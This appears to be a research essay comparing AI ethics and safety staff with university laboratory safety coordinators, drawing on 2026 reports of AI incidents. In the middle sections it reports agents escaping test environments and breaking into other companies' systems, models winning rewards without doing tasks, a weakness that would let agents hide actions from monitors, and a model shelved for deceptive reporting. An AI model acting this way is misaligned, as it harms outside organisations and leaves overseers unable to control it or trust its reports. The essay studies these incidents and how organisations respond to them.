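Kate, a PhD student who had held ethics jobs at several companies, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers. She learned each company's jargon and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. Other staff tried to make automated testing tools so easy to use that engineers would have no reason to avoid them. A research leader told Metcalf and colleagues that when a process holds people up and gives them nothing, they skip it because nobody makes them follow it.

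A tool gives less help than the health physicists did, because the engineer still has to use it and understand the result. Engineers who received fairness toolkits asked the people Ali and colleagues interviewed whether they had to score 80% or 85%. As with the clear corridors at Eastern, nobody could give them a number. Deng and colleagues describe a study in which many engineers left alone with a toolkit ran every fairness measure it offered without understanding the differences, then used the measures they had picked to claim that the model was fair.

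In *Ethics Owners*, Moss and Metcalf (2020) argue that the difficulty arises because technology companies are good at solutions that work everywhere, while the harms depend on the setting. Eastern's drain sticker could be cautious enough for every building, but it is hard to think of a fairness score cautious enough for both a hospital and a lender.

Hands-on help also takes money and people, and ethics staff often don't have enough of either. When a model needed new or relabelled data, staff sometimes had to persuade the product team to pay for it out of the project's budget. Product teams sometimes tried to hand over all the ethics work, which could not succeed where only the product team understood the model. An ethics team that agreed would also have risked others soon expecting the same, a problem Ramil warned of in biosafety.

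The evidence that help lowers resistance therefore comes mostly from people's own accounts, and it concerns tools and tact more than hands-on work. Ali and colleagues do not track whether teams that received help later accepted unwelcome recommendations, so their interviews cannot show whether engineers return favours.

### Who gets the credit

Telling engineers that ethics work makes a better product lets them take credit for the improvement. Ali and colleagues think this framing makes ethics work look legitimate to developers who would otherwise see no value in it, but they do not describe more personal kinds of credit, such as praising an engineer to her manager or putting her name on a fix. Nobody seems to have tested whether these are effective.

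There is more evidence about formal rewards. Companies reward launches, revenue and the time users spend on a product. At nearly every meeting of ethics owners that Metcalf and colleagues attended, somebody mentioned how hard it was to get a measure of ethics into annual personnel reviews. Someone had advised Dave that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics one of the company's headline targets. Deng and colleagues offer some support for this advice. A few recent studies found companies that counted good documentation towards employees' performance targets, and staff there kept documenting their work even though it was laborious.

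Measuring ethics work in order to reward it can use up the time for doing it. James, an intern at a company that made its money from users' attention, had to find evidence that its platform caused harm beyond the platform itself. The evidence had to be strong enough to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

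The better-product argument also stops working when the safest choice is worse for sales. Several interviewees mentioned a case where the answer to an ethical problem was to leave AI out of the feature. Many people in the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed said that profit arguments tended to produce superficial changes.

Ethics staff may also get little credit for their work. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) summarises research in which colleagues treated ethics duties as low-status "chores" that managers did not notice and that often fell to women and others from under-represented groups. Avoiding a harmful launch usually leaves no visible result, and Metcalf and colleagues observe that companies rarely talk about the products they decided not to release.

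### Settling a problem before anyone reports it

Ethics staff do much of their persuading in private. Dave often met engineers who feared that a fairness fix would make their model less accurate, so he would reassure them before they raised the objection. He said that in practice the fixes did not degrade the models. Some teams reacted defensively to a concern, and others politely acknowledged it but said they would do nothing.

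Ethics staff may work quietly because they have no choice, unlike the health physicists, who chose to do so even though they had the authority of licences. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, said that loudly pushing to slow or stop work was risky because the process had no place for it, and that it meant appealing to the leadership. An engineer who knows that ethics staff take this risk when they object openly has less reason to give way to them in private.

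Private persuasion still works sometimes. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) reports that AI ethics professionals occasionally had enough discretion to introduce new practices that changed products, though the paper warns against relying on them without strong regulation. None of these studies has counted how many concerns staff settled with a team and how many went to managers, a count Huising did make for scientists' complaints. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out, but the survey does not show whether a gentler approach would have done better.

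As at Eastern, when staff correct a problem quietly, the next team may learn nothing from it. Metcalf and colleagues compare technology companies to NASA before the loss of the Challenger space shuttle, when engineers and managers came to treat repeated signs of trouble as normal. They were criticising formal risk procedures, but a series of friendly, unrecorded agreements could also make trouble seem normal. Some companies now keep internal databases of failures that users report, which could help teams learn from each other's mistakes.

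### Outside pressure

Nearly all of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees named outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. Much of that pressure came from scandals, such as Cambridge Analytica's part in the 2016 American presidential election. Scandals lead companies to hire ethics staff but don't give those staff a standard to apply. Ali and colleagues' interviewees agreed that regulation would make executives take ethics seriously, especially if it carried fines, and many thought it could settle arguments about what counts as fair. They also worried about clumsy rules, such as one requiring every platform to collect its users' demographic details.

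Four surveys compared how important practitioners considered different responsible AI concerns, and privacy came first in all of them. Deng and colleagues connect this with existing privacy law. Ethics staff use such laws when they argue for resources, and the prospect of a law can help before anyone enforces it, as the expected return of the EPA helped Eastern's coordinators.

### What the work costs

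Safety and ethics staff often lose influence when a product is about to launch. Sam's teams were friendly, but they told her they had no time because they had to get to launch. Leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Morgan, a former ethics worker at a large company, said that sometimes no vice-president was willing to defend the ethics team when it got in the way of someone's launch. Deng and colleagues reviewed several studies in which staff had so little time before a release that they could check for bias only superficially.

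Reorganisations break up the relationships that staff depend on. James had three bosses in a three-month internship, and nobody could pass on the knowledge that might have kept him from repeating earlier projects. At Eastern, a favour the health physicists did for a professor could still help them years later because they and the professor were still there. An ethics worker who does an engineer a favour may find by the next quarter that the engineer reports to someone else.

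Some staff also feel personally exposed. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to discover a serious problem close to a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. He said people in such jobs often had to deliver bad news but were too junior to make the decision. Ayesha met open hostility and felt her position required her to respond diplomatically. Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020.

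More than 120 of the studies in Deng and colleagues' review mention that companies prioritize other AI development over responsible AI. Responsible AI teams are understaffed, and their members burn out from taking on work beyond their formal roles. Some of their colleagues avoid the field in favor of projects with more resources. Small companies struggle more, since many have no dedicated team. In *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, Wong (2025) argues for supporting such work with infrastructures rather than tools.

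Ali and colleagues told the people who gave these accounts that the subject was obstacles, so ethics staff with supportive managers and few complaints may have had less reason to reply. Still, studies with different samples report the same shortages of time, people and support, so the general picture is probably right.

### Safety staff at frontier developers

Nobody seems to have published an ethnography of safety staff at a frontier developer that compares with the Eastern study. Deng and colleagues, whose literature search ended in August 2025, say future research should cover OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Most of the studies they found concern older kinds of machine learning, such as models that score loan applicants. They say it is unclear whether the findings carry over to companies that build large generative models, where the pace is faster and the stakes may be higher.

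AI safety researchers rarely study the people who do this work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 peer-reviewed AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that about 1% studied people and nearly all the others measured models.

Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the wider AI safety community in 2024. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that they observed online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and found that close networks, shared jargon, trust and reputation gave a fairly small group a lot of influence over policy. This informal influence was over ideas and governments, so the study does not show how a safety researcher gets a product team to postpone a release.

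Ren and colleagues carried out the closest study of people who test generative models for a living. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its failures, or who worked closely with red teamers. The group included testers inside technology companies, outsourced testers, product managers and university researchers. Their average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience of the work. Ren and colleagues found that organisational resistance and inertia made the testing less effective, and that some risks to vulnerable users stayed hidden until after release. They excluded testers whose work did not involve harm to users, so the study provides little evidence about dangerous capabilities.

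There is no published field evidence on whether safety staff at frontier developers gain influence in any of the four ways that the ethics studies touch on. A safety researcher may well win cooperation by running a team's evaluations, repairing its data or giving its engineers the credit, but no outside observer has recorded this and compared the team with one where nobody did these things.

Such a study would be hard to arrange. Huising could follow health physicists from laboratory to laboratory for months, but Ali and colleagues had trouble getting people at technology companies to talk for half an hour. Deng and colleagues suggest that researchers could work inside a company and study it from there. The company would control their access, and perhaps what they could publish. The same review warns that outside evaluators are not truly independent when a company pays them and sets the terms.

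## How far the laboratory findings apply to AI developers

There is no field study of safety staff at a frontier developer, so everything below about what would work at one is inferred by comparing developers with Eastern and reasoning from the differences. The facts about developers come mainly from 2026 company announcements and news reports, which describe decisions much better than they describe the people who argued for them.

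Many of those reports concern software agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate, and it reported three cases in which its own models had gained access to outside systems during tests. Both companies paused some of their work.

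### Outside inspection

The EPA had picked Eastern for inspection, was due to return, and was backed by a court order. The closest equivalent for AI developers is the European Commission. According to Stan's (2026) *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission has been able since 2 August to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. If the answers fall short, it can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In September a Commission spokesman said it could recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's (2026) *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

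Legal experts disagree about whether these powers cover the summer's incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Commission also depends heavily on what companies tell it, whereas the EPA's inspectors could walk into a laboratory and see the uncapped bottles for themselves. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that her officials had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

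American oversight relies more on promises. In September the heads of several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to independent outside auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI had also pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its assessments.

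OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. They may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved and cannot access the company's internal chat system. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that this is much less than the employee-like access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

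Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. An ethnographer working under such terms could not have published much of what Eastern's coordinators said in their meetings.

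The developers choose their evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both companies at first sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this was not true of all its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with control their own conclusions. Eastern also negotiated its terms, but it could not choose another regulator, whereas a developer could decline to renew a voluntary pilot that embarrassed it.

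Courts may be stricter inspectors. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. No court has tested the allegations.

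The findings on outside inspection therefore apply only partly to AI developers. A safety researcher can tell a team that EU regulators may ask about a test, or that METR will look at it. That probably helps more than the general prospect of regulation that ethics staff described in interviews. But no inspector has yet committed, as the EPA did, to return and judge whether the whole system works.

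### Free time and outside contacts

Eastern's coordinators found the disconnected basement tanks because they had unscheduled time in their week. Anthropic's account of events there in the spring suggests that safety staff at an AI developer get such time only when somebody stops the work.

Developers train models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in artificial environments and is rewarded for success. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing these environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to judge each one the systems flagged. Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally used the model's written reasoning. The company tries to avoid this, since training on the reasoning may teach a model to hide it. Anthropic traced the mistake to several faulty settings and found other problems in code that had become messy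 over the years, much as renovations had made Eastern's plumbing hard to follow.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to the environments it used to train its models. The freeze lasted about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them. The coordinators' free time cost the university little, but stopping part of a developer's research for a month is expensive, and a friendly safety researcher could not arrange it alone. If Anthropic's case is typical, free time depends more on formal power at a developer than it did at Eastern.

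Asking outsiders is also riskier for AI safety staff than for laboratory safety coordinators. A coordinator could telephone a hospital or another university without permission to ask, for example, how long to leave blood in bleach, and nobody stood to lose money if a competitor learned the answer. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which they deny. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni's claim that OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns.

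Nothing published settles who is right. The three also warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, staff will be slower to ask an outsider a question, even when the rules allow it.

### Regular access when agents do the work

The argument for frequent visits applies well to AI developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Gillum and Vogel made the same point about the period between approvals and inspections in biosafety. Apollo sells the kind of testing it recommends, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing of the summer's incidents supports the argument.

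It is less clear whom a safety researcher should visit when a model writes much of the code. Anthropic said in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of productivity.

A student may agree to close a laboratory door partly because the safety officer once helped with a spill. AI agents do not owe people favours, and developers shape their behaviour through training, instructions and technical limits. Anthropic now advises organisations that test its models to state boundaries in the instructions, such as not using the internet, and to run a monitor that can end the task. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored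 models.

People still choose the instructions and decide how to respond to alarms. Anthropic found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. A trusted colleague might have persuaded those reviewers to look again. Personal influence would apply to fewer people, but each would matter more, because an engineer who changes a template changes everything that agents later build from it.

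Agents could also take away the menial work that gives safety staff a reason to visit. If a safety researcher sends an agent to repair a team's broken tests, she learns about as little as the biosafety officers learned from their waste contractor. An engineer who has an agent may not need her to repair the tests at all. Nobody has studied this, and agents could instead give safety staff more time to talk to people.

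### Do researchers need the safety staff?

Researchers at developers may depend on safety staff somewhat more than Eastern's scientists did, for two reasons.

Safety work can improve the model. Anthropic rolled back three days of training on one model in February because it was learning to win rewards without doing the tasks. Spotting this early saves the training team wasted work. The outside firm Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This resembles the health physicists' waste round more closely than anything in the interviews with ethics staff does, since their messages mostly asked engineers for something.

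The other reason is that some AI developers have formal requirements that, like Eastern's radioisotope licences, a team must meet before it can start. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning that uses tools, once a model reaches a certain capability. Anthropic required its teams to have every repaired environment certified again before they used it in training.

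AI safety staff may also be able to threaten to leave, a threat that would have had little force from a health physicist. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argued that more OpenAI researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Several of the company's senior safety and ethics staff had already left. But a person can use this threat only once, and anyone who leaves can no longer check the next training run.

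Good standing did not protect the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed. People who commented on the dismissals, including some quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, described them as central to the company's recent safety work. These commenters were sympathetic to the researchers, but two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, so they were not marginal.

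### Accidents that leave the room

Moving a needle from the trash to a proper container removes most of the danger. But when an AI agent gets into another organisation's systems, the people affected may not know it happened, even after the developer fixes its test environment. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

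The warning also matters to other developers. If OpenAI had repaired its environment quietly, Anthropic might not have searched its own tests that month. The Straits Times describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents found a flaw in a common data-compression tool. The tool's developers had fixed the underlying fault in February without knowing it was a security risk, but they did not release a new version, so anyone using the old one remained exposed until OpenAI reported the flaw.

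The health physicists' practice of correcting scientists privately therefore suits only minor faults that have affected nothing outside the company. Staff still need to record these faults, because another team may have copied the same settings. The record need not be public straight away, since attackers can use details of a weakness before anyone has fixed it.

Eastern's test of whether someone broke a rule on purpose is also hard to apply to AI agents. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and it was still trying to work out whether they had knowingly ignored signs that the systems they reached were real.

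AI developers' monitoring tools are also less trustworthy than a laboratory's instruments. A spill cannot interfere with a Geiger counter, but the research groups METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

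### Who stopped the work in 2026

At Eastern, the decisions that mattered were usually small, such as whether to bottle a liquid, and the person at the bench made them. Important decisions at an AI developer include whether to continue an expensive training run and whether to release a model. The best evidence about how safety staff influence those decisions comes from a handful of cases in which companies stopped.

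OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It cited the Hugging Face incident and evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written policy on dangerous capabilities. A formal threshold was therefore part of the reason, though Axios reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the policy, most of which dated from 2023. Outside pressure may also have mattered, since the pause followed a public scandal. Neither OpenAI nor Axios says who inside the company argued for the pause.

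The next pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models while it strengthened its defences, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI attributes the pause to this incident, but does not say in its account whether a written rule required the pause or a person chose it.

In late September OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and reporting accurately on its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model did worse than the previous version on two safety tests, which Jain did not name, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

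These reports do not say whether the bar was a formal threshold written down beforehand, who applied it, or whether Jain could have stopped the release if Altman had wanted it. The company was under heavy public criticism at the time. A safety team that had earned its colleagues' trust might also have found it easier to get a bad result accepted, but the reports do not show whether that happened.

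Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes this move together with the pauses that followed the summer's incidents, but according to Anthropic's own account, most of the security effort came before those pauses. In early April, its security team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Teams had to meet strict criteria before they could return to their previous projects. Anthropic then paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks after the July incidents.

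The April effort is the best evidence that internal staff have real power, because it cannot have been a response to the July scandal. Anthropic says it acted because its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It does not explain how the security team got the authority, whether executives had to be persuaded, or whether anybody's personal standing helped. The effort also protected Anthropic's own models and its customers' data, which executives have commercial reasons to value. They might not have approved as much spending to protect outsiders.

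The companies in all these cases name incidents, risks and thresholds, and none credits the relationships that safety staff had built. This is only weak evidence that relationships did not matter, because Eastern's senior managers also overlooked how the coordinators worked, and ethnographers took several years to describe that work.

Even a formal rule for stopping work can leave room for judgement. Under OpenAI's August rules, the most serious kind of alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they "are expected to pause the activity". Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic. If a person still has to carry out the pause, it matters whether that person expects to be thanked or blamed for it.

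### A hypothetical safety researcher

Suppose a safety researcher called Lena works at a developer and has no power to stop anything. A training team's evaluations keep crashing overnight, so she offers to look after them for a month. The team has 300 training environments, most written by agents under the direction of six engineers. Every morning she repairs whatever broke and reads the records of what the model did.

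Within two weeks she has learned things she would not have found in any report. About 30 of the tasks are impossible, and agents often look for a way around a task they cannot complete. One engineer, Tom, dismisses nearly every warning because the first dozen he received were false alarms. The team has promised its vice-president a finished model by the end of the month.

She fixes the faulty alarm first, so Tom is interrupted less and starts to read the remaining warnings. She can now ask for things that take the team a few hours, such as withdrawing the impossible tasks or adding clear limits to the template that agents use to write new ones. Tom changes the template, and she tells his manager that he did it. She also logs each fault without naming anyone, so that other teams can check for it. This is close to what the health physicists did, and it would probably work about as well.

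In the fourth week she finds a record showing that the model reached another company's server through a connection somebody had left open. Tom closes the connection within an hour, apologises, and asks her not to take the matter further, because the model is due in nine days. He has been helpful and isn't hiding anything sinister.

She can't agree. The server's owner does not know what happened, and other teams may have copied the same settings. One record cannot show whether the model did this in other runs. Somebody has to stop the training, search the earlier records and tell the other company. Tom has no authority to do any of this, and his manager would miss the deadline. The team may give her a few hours out of goodwill, but it won't give her nine days.

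At this point she needs formal power, or access to somebody who has it. A rule like OpenAI's would help if a monitor had raised the alert, but a person found this problem, so the company would need to let her start the rule's time limit too. The person who decides should not answer to whoever promised the model by the end of the month. If the managers refuse, she would also need a protected way to go to an outside evaluator or regulator, since the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals shows that an improvised approach could end badly.

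Her month with the team still matters. Without it she might never have seen the record, and she can help with the search because she knows the environments. She should tell Tom before she reports the incident. He may show her less next time, especially if he thinks she had a choice. A rule requiring her to report would make it easier for them to keep working together.
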